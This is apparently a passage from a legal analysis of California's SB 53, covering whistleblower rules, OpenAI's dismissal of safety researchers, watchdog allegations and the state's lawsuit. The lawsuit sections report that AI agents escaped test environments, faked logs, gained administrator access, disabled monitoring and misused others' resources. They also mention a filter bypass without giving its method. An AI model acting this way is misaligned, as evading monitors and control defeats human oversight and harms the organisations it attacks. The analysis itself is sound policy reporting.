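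Section 1102.5 usually protects even covered employees better when they report a violation of SB 53, because it covers disclosures to more recipients. Unlike section 1107.1, it also expressly protects disclosures that are part of an employee's job, and employees whom the employer merely suspects of going to the authorities. Covered employees need section 1107.1 mainly for reporting dangers that break no law. They can rely on both sections, since SB 53 leaves section 1102.5 intact and makes its own remedies cumulative.

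### How a retaliation case runs

In a hypothetical case, a safety engineer tells the Attorney General on 1 March that a developer has published results for a test it never ran. On 15 April the developer dismisses the engineer for missing deadlines, and the engineer sues.

The engineer must first show by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning more likely than not, that the report was a "contributing factor" in the dismissal, though it need not be the main reason. A manager's angry email about the report would help, and the timing of the dismissal might too.

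The burden of proof then shifts to the developer, which must show by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have dismissed the engineer anyway for legitimate and independent reasons. Written warnings from January about deadlines might meet that standard, but a manager's unsupported recollection probably wouldn't. If the court finds both explanations about equally plausible at this stage, the engineer wins.

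The same burdens already apply to claims under section 1102.5. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), the California Supreme Court held that employees bringing such claims don't have to prove that the employer's stated reason was a pretext. SB 53 uses almost the same wording, so courts will probably read it the same way.

While the case continues, a superior court can grant the engineer temporary relief, such as an order that the company take the engineer back. The engineer needs to show only reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. The court must also consider whether the company's conduct would discourage other covered employees from using their rights. An appeal doesn't suspend the order. The company can still discipline the engineer for unrelated conduct.

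A court can make the developer pay the legal fees of an employee who wins. SB 53 is less clear about other compensation. Luskin criticises it for not specifying back pay, compensatory damages or punitive damages, and for setting no time limit for claims. Mondaq's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector*, a law firm's note for employers, reads SB 53 as allowing employees to seek damages for any harm they suffer. LawAI also thinks the existing Labor Code remedies apply. That seems the better reading, but Luskin is probably right that companies will litigate the point.

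The official penalty for retaliation is small. LawAI puts it at up to $10,000 per violation, or 0.002% of the revenue threshold for a large frontier developer. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53, but not for retaliation. A damages award or a reinstatement order would be a stronger deterrent. Luskin notes, however, that SB 53 allows arbitration agreements, so some employees may have to bring their claims in private.

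Many employees of AI companies also hold shares, which may be worth more than their salaries. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a US Senate committee in 2024 that departing staff risked losing all their equity unless they agreed not to criticise the company. In a December 2025 investigation of SB 53, the San Francisco Public Press objected that the law doesn't mention such clawbacks. Under section 1107.2, a loss in the value of equity is not a loss of property. The Public Press reads this as a limit on what a whistleblower can recover, but it more likely affects the definitions, so that a fall in a company's share price doesn't count towards a billion dollars of damage. Taking away an employee's shares because of a protected report would presumably be retaliation, though the chapter doesn't define that term.

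### Criticisms and replies

Early drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, corporate officers and board members as well as employees, according to the Public Press. In early September 2025, lawmakers narrowed the new protection to employees with responsibility for critical safety incidents. An official analysis for the California Assembly lists the removal of contractors among the changes. The expert report that Senator Wiener based the bill on had recommended protecting contractors and third parties.

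Contractors do much of the work that tests safety claims. LawAI notes that AI companies often use them for safety evaluations and for red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. Some may still qualify as employees. LawAI thinks a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract could argue that they do, and the note on Mondaq advises employers to plan for California's broad definition of an employee. A freelancer on a two-week testing job would be much less likely to qualify.

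Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower class to the Public Press. Gandhi said that protecting too many people would increase the number who might use the law unfairly against companies, and that companies also wanted to protect their trade secrets. Those concerns are fair for disclosures to the press but weaker for SB 53, which protects only disclosures to public authorities and within the company. A contractor's confidential report to the Attorney General would put few secrets at risk.

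Critics also object to the danger threshold. LawAI observes that the wording seems to exclude a risk of 49 deaths, while New York's general whistleblower law covers significant harm to even one person. The single-incident rule could exclude a model that threatened hundreds of people in separate events. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, told the Public Press that an employee would need "a crystal ball" to prove how much damage a risk would cause.

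Rosenberg overstates the burden, since the employee needs only reasonable cause, not proof. But even a well-informed employee may struggle to say whether a flaw could kill 20 people or 200, and could lose their job by guessing wrong. LawAI is right to worry that this uncertainty will deter people from reporting.

An employee can report a false statement or a skipped framework test before anyone gets hurt, and a covered employee can also warn of a catastrophic danger in advance. The Public Press misread the law when it reported that, apart from predictions of catastrophe, employees could report safety problems only after someone had suffered injury or death. The harm requirement it describes appears in the definition of a critical safety incident, which the Labor Code uses to decide who is a covered employee, not what that employee can report.

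Wiener called the protection for reporting lawful but unsafe practices "a very bold new step". Section 1102.5 lacks this protection because it covers only violations of law. The Public Press found similar protection in federal laws for aviation, cars and railways, and in California's health care law, all of which also cover contractors. SB 53 therefore gives AI safety staff a right that most Californian employees lack, but on narrower terms than in several other dangerous industries.

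The law also does not protect employees' relatives. LawAI points out that both partners in a Bay Area couple often work in AI, so an employee may fear for a spouse's job too.

Neither section protects an employee who speaks to the press, even if danger is imminent, whereas EU whistleblower law does under certain conditions. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon left Anthropic after three years and warned the public about AI in posts that 100 million people saw, as Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reported. SB 53 would not have protected a current employee who published a similar warning, and it doesn't mention former employees.

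Protecting every public disclosure could help attackers, since an employee might describe an unpatched flaw. A narrower rule could protect public disclosure only after an authority had failed to act on a serious danger. Without such a rule, a covered employee whose report the Attorney General ignores can report to a federal authority but can't safely tell the public.

Employees may also doubt that officials would understand their reports. In *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*, Ganz and Koch cite a survey of frontier lab employees in which every respondent had little or no confidence that the government would understand and act on their concerns. Koch's organisation, the AI Whistleblower Initiative, ran the survey, and Ganz and Koch don't say how many people responded. They also report that the Attorney General's office planned to hire an AI expert, which could help more than another legal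 right would.

Luskin prefers a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Charles Grassley proposed in May 2025. It would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, void arbitration agreements, and protect good-faith reports without any threshold of deaths or damage.

### OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. In the first coverage, collected in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI said the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Journal later named them as Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang.

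The three gave their own accounts on 8 October, when they published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. Two of them had helped to investigate the Hugging Face hack, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, and Redwood Research had also examined with OpenAI's permission. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) set out what each researcher said about the dismissals:

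- **Korbak** was the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation. Korbak said the company gave the reason only verbally, that it concerned the way he had communicated with METR, and that nobody told him what he had said or done wrong.
- **Balesni** said that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing the company's intellectual property and called the dismissals "pretextual".
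- **Wang** said that OpenAI fired her for accessing an executive's email. According to Wang, she had once needed the access for work and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The researchers wrote in their letter that Balesni had worked with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI models, and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The three also feared that the company's communications about their dismissals would discourage colleagues from openly disagreeing about safety.

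OpenAI rejected this account. It said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It told NPR that the three had individually or jointly violated policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also shared a memo in which an unnamed research leader strongly agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter and denied that OpenAI fired people for raising concerns. METR declined to comment to NPR.

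OpenAI has not publicly specified what information it says the researchers mishandled, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. The researchers also have not published the evidence a court would need.

### Whether SB 53 would protect contact with METR

OpenAI is clearly a frontier developer under SB 53, and at least the two researchers who investigated the hack have a good argument that they were covered employees. California officials decided that the hack wasn't a reportable critical safety incident, but that shouldn't affect whether the researchers were covered. A covered employee needs responsibility for the *risk* of such incidents, and agents that escape a test and fake their logs plainly bear on that risk.

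The main obstacle is that METR, the recipient, is a private nonprofit. A message to it doesn't appear to qualify under section 1107.1, even if the message revealed a serious danger or a false safety claim, because METR is neither the Attorney General nor a federal authority and had no authority over OpenAI's employees. Section 1102.5 doesn't seem to help either, because METR is not a government agency or a public body. That section also protects disclosures that are part of an employee's job, but this would help Korbak only if the disclosure had gone to a recipient on the statute's list.

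A lawyer might argue that METR was acting for OpenAI, so talking to METR's investigators was like talking to colleagues with authority to investigate. This argument is difficult to make because both sections refer to an employee. OpenAI's permission for the investigation might show that some of the sharing was authorised, which would help to rebut an accusation of misconduct, but it wouldn't make METR one of the recipients to whom disclosures are legally protected.

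The researchers would have a better claim if, before OpenAI dismissed them, they had raised a qualifying concern with a manager or with a covered colleague who could investigate it. They say they were outspoken about safety, but the public accounts don't show that any of them reported a violation of SB 53 or a specific catastrophic danger through a protected channel. General support for slowing AI development might not be enough. Their October letter can't have caused the dismissals, because it came after them.

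If one of them could prove they made such a report and that it contributed to their dismissal, OpenAI would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. The alleged policy violations would be central to its defence. In Wang's case, the court would have to consider why she still had access to the executive's email, whether she used it improperly, and whether OpenAI had treated other employees the same way. In Korbak's case, the lack of written reasons could make it harder for OpenAI to meet the standard, though it may have unpublished records.

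The researchers may have claims outside both statutes. Luskin notes that California courts already allow employees to sue over dismissals that violate public policy, without meeting SB 53's thresholds. The researchers would still have to identify a public policy that OpenAI had violated.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded that AI companies alone decide, for now, what the public learns about their safety incidents. SB 53 limits that control by letting employees go to the authorities, but it leaves companies largely free to decide what staff may tell an independent evaluator such as METR. An employee who learns something METR ought to know but the company wants to withhold would be safer telling the Attorney General than METR, though the Attorney General's staff may understand it less well.

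### Use of the law so far

The dismissals attracted political attention. On 31 October, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* that twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives had written to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asking him to protect whistleblowers and asking the company to maintain a pause on its models until independent oversight existed. Their letter had no legal force under SB 53.

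No lawsuit, labour complaint or state investigation over the dismissals appears to have become public by early December 2026. The researchers still have time, because employees generally have a year to bring a retaliation complaint to California's Labor Commissioner. No one is publicly known to have used section 1107.1, either to report a developer to the Attorney General or to challenge retaliation, though employees may have made confidential reports or used a developer's internal channel.

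The Attorney General's annual reports, due from 1 January 2027, must cover the reports from covered employees that the Attorney General has reviewed. SB 53 does not require them to include reports that other employees make under section 1102.5, internal complaints that never leave a company, or the number of retaliation cases. Because so few developers are known to come under the law, the Attorney General may also have to keep the details vague to avoid revealing who complained.

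## False safety statements and the California Attorney General

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Large frontier developers must also follow their published frameworks and tell the truth about whether they do. These rules are the closest the statute comes to a direct way to contest a safety claim, but only the California Attorney General can sue for a penalty for violations.

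By early December 2026, a watchdog group had twice publicly accused OpenAI of violating SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta had also sued the company over its safety claims, but the two laws his complaint lists first are much older than SB 53.

### What developers may not say

No frontier developer may make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its frontier models or about how it manages that risk. Large frontier developers also may not make such statements about how they have implemented or complied with their frameworks.

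SB 53's ban on false or misleading safety statements isn't limited to the documents the law requires, so it could cover a blog post, an interview or a letter to a legislator. A half-truth could also be misleading. Suppose a developer reports that its filter blocked 98% of requests for help with making a pathogen, but leaves out a method that beat the filter most of the time. The figure may be accurate, but readers would overestimate the protection.

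The statute doesn't define "materially". In other areas of law, courts usually ask whether a reasonable person would consider the information important. Reporting a test that never happened would probably be material, but giving the wrong date for a test probably wouldn't.

The first part of the ban applies only to catastrophic risk, so it may not cover a claim about a filter that mainly stops human criminals from hacking. The second part covers claims about anything the developer has put in its framework. The researcher who bypassed a cyber filter in 140 of 200 attempts should therefore look for a published statement that the filter meets a standard in the framework.

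The ban doesn't apply to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was "reasonable under the circumstances". Because both conditions must hold, a sincere but careless claim could still break the law, as could one that looked reasonable to outsiders but that the company knew was false.

The exception protects honest mistakes about models that even their makers don't fully understand. If the developer published its 98% figure after competent testing, the researcher's later result wouldn't make the original statement unlawful. But if the developer received that result, had no good answer to it and repeated the figure, it would have more trouble showing good faith. An outsider with strong evidence therefore has reason to send it to the developer and keep a dated copy.

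### The duty to follow the framework

A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. Failing to follow the framework is a violation even if the developer never made a false statement about it. The good-faith exception covers only statements, so a developer that sincerely misread its own framework could still be liable for not following it.

This duty is often easier for outsiders to use than the ban on false statements, because they can compare a public promise with a public system card and don't have to show what anyone at the company knew. But they need the version of the framework that applied on the day the model came out, since a developer can change it. The developer has 30 days to publish a material change and its justification, so it could lawfully weaken a commitment, release a model the next day and publish the new wording weeks later.

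Developers write their own commitments, so a company that promises specific tests gives challengers more to check than one that promises "appropriate" testing. This could encourage developers to write vaguely, though a very vague framework might not describe everything the statute requires.

### Penalties and the Attorney General's discretion

Civil penalties depend on the severity of the violation, up to one million dollars each. They apply to large frontier developers that make a prohibited statement, fail to follow their own framework, fail to publish or send a required document, or fail to report an incident. The first part of the ban also covers smaller frontier developers, but they do not appear in the penalty clause.

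One million dollars is 0.2% of $500 million, the annual revenue above which a frontier developer counts as large. The total penalty could be higher if a court found many violations, but SB 53 doesn't specify how to count them. If a developer left three required risk ratings out of one report, a court might count one violation or three.

Only the Attorney General can sue for these penalties. SB 53 gives researchers, customers and watchdog groups no right to sue. They can send evidence to the Attorney General's office, but the office doesn't have to act on it. A useful submission would quote the commitment, give the dates of the framework and the model's release, and identify the passage in the system card that conflicts with the commitment.

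The office may also have little time to act. SB 53 sets no deadline for penalty actions, and California's default limit for suing over a statutory penalty owed to the state is one year. If that limit applies, the time to sue over a violation from early February 2026 could run out in early February 2027.

### The first allegation: GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in early February 2026. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the model was the first to reach the "high" category for cybersecurity risk under the Preparedness Framework, the company's internal system for classifying dangerous capabilities. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, then accused OpenAI of releasing the model without safeguards the framework required.

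Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cyber risk, meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its true capabilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before release.

OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. It admitted the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. In that report, OpenAI said a model needs the extra safeguards only when high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. The company said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability in its tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group,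 had confirmed this.

The dispute is partly about what the framework required. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules before the release.

The other question is whether GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure such autonomy and relies on proxy tests. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. This makes OpenAI's confidence harder to accept without seeing the test results, though it doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had enough autonomy to trigger the safeguards.

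OpenAI's explanation would help it more against a charge of false statements than against a charge of breaking the framework. If the wording was ambiguous, the company could argue that it honestly and reasonably believed it had complied. But a court would still have to decide what the framework meant, and SB 53 has no rule for interpreting one. Courts sometimes read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, and the Attorney General could ask for the same here. A developer would answer that a framework isn't a contract and that a company shouldn't pay a penalty for breaking a rule it couldn't have identified in advance.

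The Attorney General's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing state laws, including those on AI safety, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No public action on this allegation appears to have followed by early December.

### The second allegation: missing risk tiers

OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. In September, The Midas Project accused the company of breaking the framework with three releases: the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September.

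Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI said in the framework that it would assess each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would assign the model a tier from one to three for each risk, and each tier has its own mitigations. None of the system cards for the three releases mentioned the tiers or had sections matching the four categories.

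The allegation is weaker for manipulation than for the other three categories, because the framework defines no tiers for it.

OpenAI again said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It told Fortune that its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and that the newer document explains how those practices align with specific regulations. OpenAI had published evaluations of GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 under the Preparedness Framework, and had rated Astra "critical" for cybersecurity, the highest level.

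That answer is fairly good for cyber risk, because readers of the Astra card learn that OpenAI considers the model extremely capable at hacking, even without a tier number. But the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for loss of control. OpenAI disclosed in the Astra card that the model's reasoning had become harder to monitor, but without a tier, outsiders can't tell which promised mitigations that finding requires.

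OpenAI could also argue that it promised to assign tiers but not to publish them, and that it assigned them internally. That defence would be difficult because SB 53 requires the company's transparency reports to include the results of its catastrophic-risk assessments. OpenAI would have to explain why the tiers weren't among those results or, if it never assigned them, how it followed the framework. Its best reply is probably that the published evaluations were the required assessments under different names, which again is more convincing for cyber risk than for loss of control.

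Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune that companies can choose their own rules under SB 53 and only have to follow them. Missing tiers therefore matter even if OpenAI managed the risks well. If the company had done equivalent work, an official might still consider the omission minor and set a low penalty. At the maximum penalty, OpenAI would owe three million dollars for three releases if each release counted as one violation, or nine million if each missing tier in the three defined categories counted separately.

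The two allegations also raise the question of which document was binding at the time. The February dispute was about the Preparedness Framework. Forlini describes the later Frontier Governance Framework as the document SB 53 requires, although the law had applied since January. In Nolan's account, OpenAI defended its reading of the Preparedness Framework and did not argue that it was free to ignore that document. A company with several overlapping safety policies should state which one it accepts as its framework under SB 53, or challengers may spend months on the wrong one.

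The state does not appear to have responded publicly to the September allegation. By then, the Attorney General was already investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack, but his public statements about that investigation do not connect it to the Midas Project's claims.

### From investigation to lawsuit

Bonta opened the investigation in early September. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), a summary of a Politico report, quoted him as saying his office had been "engaged with this incident since the start". He also said he was watching whether the AI industry complied with state laws on consumer protection, antitrust, data security, privacy and civil rights, a list that did not include SB 53.

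A year earlier, Bonta had been one of the officials who cleared OpenAI's restructuring, after the company signed a binding agreement with security commitments, including a review of each model's safety and security by an internal committee. The state can enforce these commitments without relying on SB 53's definitions, but they apply only to OpenAI.

At the end of September, Attorney General Bonta served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a formal demand for information (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The power to demand records when investigating possible violations comes from the Attorney General's general authority under state law, not from SB 53.

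California and OpenAI disagree about how well the company cooperated with the state's investigation. The state says in its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which described selected security incidents only in general terms. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of repeatedly obstructing the investigation and withholding the full list of incidents it knew about. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the Attorney General's office and will continue to.

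Bonta sued the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and the company OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026.

### What the state says was deceptive

The state mainly argues that OpenAI told the public it tested dangerous models safely when it did not. The state says the company repeatedly promised robust monitoring and test environments secure enough to stop models from breaking out, and also assured the public that it kept experimental tests under strict control and constant oversight.

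The state says OpenAI deliberately removed or omitted safeguards during training and experiments, and broke its internal policies. In the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, the company allegedly ignored or missed signs that its agents had already left the test environment and were misusing other organisations' resources. OpenAI itself says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack, days after it happened.

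The complaint also describes later discoveries, including that agents had gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems. The state says OpenAI recently admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

That figure matters because it came from the state's own investigation, while SB 53's reporting rules had not required OpenAI to report even the Hugging Face attack. But it doesn't show how serious the other events were. "Loss of control" could mean an attack on another company or an agent briefly reaching a website it wasn't supposed to use. Outsiders would need descriptions of the events and the total number of tests to judge how badly the events contradict OpenAI's claims.

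Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta also relies on two of OpenAI's recent disclosures. In early October, the company said that agents it used internally had been able to disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. A month later, it published research finding that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.

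These disclosures support the state's claim that monitoring was unreliable, but they don't show that OpenAI's earlier statements were false when it made them. The company may have discovered some of the weaknesses only afterwards. Evidence from before the hack, such as ignored warnings or internal policies that staff had broken, would be more damaging.

OpenAI's earlier explanation that its test conditions differed from normal deployment won't help much here, since the disputed statements were about the tests. A stronger defence might be that words such as "robust" are too vague to be false, because courts often treat a company's general praise of its own products as something no reasonable person would rely on. A claim of constant oversight is easier to check, provided the state can produce the exact statement.

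OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He said that since the hack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards, and created a framework for identifying agents that act against its instructions or goals. Johnson notes that METR and other evaluators have told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models under test, or on prompt instructions to restrain them. This supports OpenAI's point that the problem is common, but that isn't a defence for a company that told the public it had solved the problem.

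### The laws behind the suit

The state's first ground is the Unfair Competition Law, which Lecher (2026) describes in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* as a law against unfair, unlawful or fraudulent business practices. Each of the three is a separate basis for a claim. To show that a practice is fraudulent, the state normally has to show that members of the public were likely to be deceived. It doesn't have to prove that the company intended to deceive anyone or that a particular person relied on the statement.

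California courts have applied this law to what companies say about their own conduct. In *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), the state's Supreme Court held that Nike could be sued under it for publicly defending working conditions in its suppliers' factories. Nike had argued that the US Constitution protected its statements as part of a public debate. OpenAI could make a similar argument about its safety publications, but *Kasky* would be a serious obstacle.

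The second ground is public nuisance, a much older doctrine that covers conditions harming a community or a considerable number of people. Boone reports that Bonta regards OpenAI's practices as a nuisance because they could put critical infrastructure, institutions and the public at risk. The state doesn't need to prove a false statement for this claim, so it could lose the argument about deception and still obtain an order on testing.

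Nuisance is probably the less certain ground. In 2017, a California appeals court upheld most of a nuisance judgment against companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing of its dangers. In 2021, a California trial judge rejected local governments' nuisance claims against opioid manufacturers. OpenAI might argue that it fixed the environment involved in the July hack and that fear of future incidents isn't a present nuisance. The state would answer that the company continues to develop and test increasingly powerful models without adequate controls.

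California wants civil penalties and an order requiring OpenAI to change its practices. Boone reports that California also wants the company to give up profits from the practices the state calls risky. No court appears to have ruled by early December.

### Does the case use SB 53?

The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and the Civil Code's public nuisance provision. The state doesn't name SB 53 in the opening paragraphs, and Lecher, Boone and Johnson don't mention it in their reporting on the case.

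Although the state didn't put SB 53 at the front of its case, the law could still be part of it. The Unfair Competition Law treats a violation of almost any other law as an "unlawful" business practice, so the state could rely on a breach of SB 53 within that claim without citing the statute in the caption. The accusation that OpenAI ignored its own internal policies resembles SB 53's duty to follow a published framework, but the internal policies and the framework may be different documents. It is therefore not publicly known whether the lawsuit is also the first enforcement of SB 53.

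The older laws have practical advantages for the state.

| | SB 53 | Unfair Competition Law | Public nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can sue | The Attorney General | The Attorney General, some local prosecutors, and private parties who lost money or property | Public prosecutors, and private parties who suffered special harm |
| What they must show | A violation of one of the statute's duties | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice | Substantial and unreasonable harm to a community or many people |
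| Good-faith exception | For statements only | None for fraudulent practices | None |
| Money | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $2,500 per violation, in cases brought by public prosecutors | The cost of removing the nuisance |
| Orders to change conduct | Not mentioned | Yes | Yes |
| Time limit | Probably one year | Four years | None for public prosecutors while the nuisance continues |

The Attorney General can use the older laws without proving that a statement concerned catastrophic risk. That matters for the July hack because the damage was far below SB 53's threshold. A court can also order a company to change how it tests models, which is likely to matter more to OpenAI than a million-dollar penalty.

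The Unfair Competition Law caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but a company that repeats a misleading claim to many people can accumulate violations quickly. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson under this law and the state's false advertising law for deceptive marketing of pelvic mesh implants.

Litigation also gives the state better access to evidence. The state can demand test logs and internal messages and question employees under oath, and a judge can punish a party that refuses. Some of that material may eventually become public, though OpenAI can ask the court to protect trade secrets and security details. SB 53's confidential summaries don't give officials a comparable way to check what a developer tells them.

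SB 53 still has advantages. It turns a developer's published framework into a legal duty, so the Attorney General doesn't have to show that breaking a promise deceived anyone, and its maximum penalty per violation is 400 times higher. An SB 53 case over the missing risk tiers would be simpler than one over the events of July, because most of the evidence is already on OpenAI's website.

### Suits by private groups

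Private groups have also used the older law. Irreplaceable Education Fund et al.'s *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), dated a few days before the state's suit, brings claims against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies. The four nonprofit plaintiffs, Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI, ask for a court order but no money.

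Unlike Attorney General Bonta, who says OpenAI's assurances were false, the nonprofits rely on the developers' own warnings, which they say are true. They quote the companies' leaders on the danger of catastrophe, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put the chance of AI going "really, really badly" at about 25%. The nonprofits argue that the developers have no realistic plan to prevent further harm and no reliable method for controlling their systems.

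This makes the case less useful for testing a particular safety claim, but it could force the companies to explain in court how their warnings fit with their assurances. A developer can consistently hold that AI in general is very dangerous and that its current model is acceptably safe, but it would then need evidence for the claim about its model.

The nonprofits' first difficulty will be standing, the right to bring the case. Since 2004, private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law have had to show that they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. In *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), the state's Supreme Court held that an organisation can meet this test if it diverted staff time and other resources to respond to a practice that threatened its mission, but that it can't rely on the cost of the lawsuit itself.

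If the nonprofits or a similar group have standing, they might be able to use a breach of SB 53 as the "unlawful" practice. California courts have allowed private plaintiffs to borrow statutes even when those statutes gave them no right to sue. Developers would argue that the legislature intended only the Attorney General to enforce SB 53. Plaintiffs could answer that the restriction covers only civil penalties, which they wouldn't be seeking. The plaintiffs' reading seems closer to the text, but no court appears to have decided the point. If the plaintiffs are right, watchdog groups could ask a judge to enforce a developer's published framework without waiting for the Attorney General.

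### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

Congress could close this channel by passing a law that overrides, or pre-empts, state AI rules. In spring 2025, before SB 53 became law, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing many state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1.

The idea returned that autumn, when it was proposed for the annual defence bill. Bonta joined a bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general in opposing it (California Attorney General, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025). They accepted that AI could transform many fields but argued that states must be able to use existing laws and develop new approaches to its risks. Congress passed the defence bill in December 2025 without the provision.

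On 11 December 2025, a few days before Congress passed the bill, President Donald Trump signed an executive order on state AI laws. It told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge them in court, and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too burdensome. The order singled out laws that force developers to disclose information in ways that might violate the First Amendment. SB 53 consists largely of disclosure duties, so it is an obvious candidate for such a challenge.

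An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the federal government would have to challenge the law in court. It could cite *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), in which a federal appeals court found that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report on how they moderate certain kinds of content. California could reply that facts about a product's safety differ from opinions about controversial speech. The ban on false statements would be easier to defend than the duty to publish, since the Constitution gives little protection to misleading commercial claims.

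Congress does not appear to have passed a law overriding SB 53 as of early December 2026, and OpenAI still said in September that it complied with the statute. But Congress can consider overriding it again at any time, and the annual defence bill is a regular opportunity to do so.

If Congress overrode only state laws written specifically for AI, California would lose SB 53's framework duty and its ban on false statements. Developers' frameworks would become voluntary again unless federal law replaced the duty. The Attorney General could still sue over deceptive safety claims under the Unfair Competition Law, but could no longer base the claim on a breach of SB 53. A broader law that barred states from regulating how companies develop AI models could also threaten the court orders on testing that Bonta wants against OpenAI.

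## Outside evaluators and auditors

Many safety claims are hard to check without testing the model, ideally with its safeguards off, and outsiders rarely get that access without the developer's consent. The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories, with some exceptions, to bring in outside testers, but mostly lets them choose the testers. California doesn't require outside testing. In September 2026 it adopted two laws that set standards for evaluators and auditors, but neither requires developers to hire one.

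### When the Code requires outside testing

A signatory of the Code must have independent external evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to its own staff. Appendix 3.5 of the Safety and Security chapter allows two exceptions:

1. The model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.
2. The developer searched early for qualified evaluators but could not appoint any.

The first exception mainly helps developers release minor updates. A model that clearly outperforms its predecessor shouldn't qualify, because the comparison depends partly on benchmark results.

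Developers could abuse the second exception more easily. The Code gives a public call open for 20 business days as an example of an adequate search. Since qualified evaluators are scarce, a developer could hold such a call, appoint nobody and release the model. It would then have to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the lack of outside testing in its Model Report. The AI Office could ask who applied and why the developer turned them down.

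To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the relevant risk, experience in testing models and good information security, and they must agree to protect the developer's confidential information. The developer is the first to judge whether they meet these conditions. It must give evaluators adequate access, information, time and resources. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is reasonable for most evaluations.

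### Access after release

The Code's rules for monitoring released models are more useful to a challenger. Under Measure 3.5, a signatory must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version of its model and the version with the fewest safeguards. If the model writes out its reasoning, evaluators should be able to read it. The exception for similarly safe models applies too.

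The researcher whose prompt got past a cyber filter in 140 of 200 attempts could apply for this access and repeat the requests without the filter. The AI Office could also repeat them without the filter under Article 92. The results would help answer a developer's claim that the responses were harmless.
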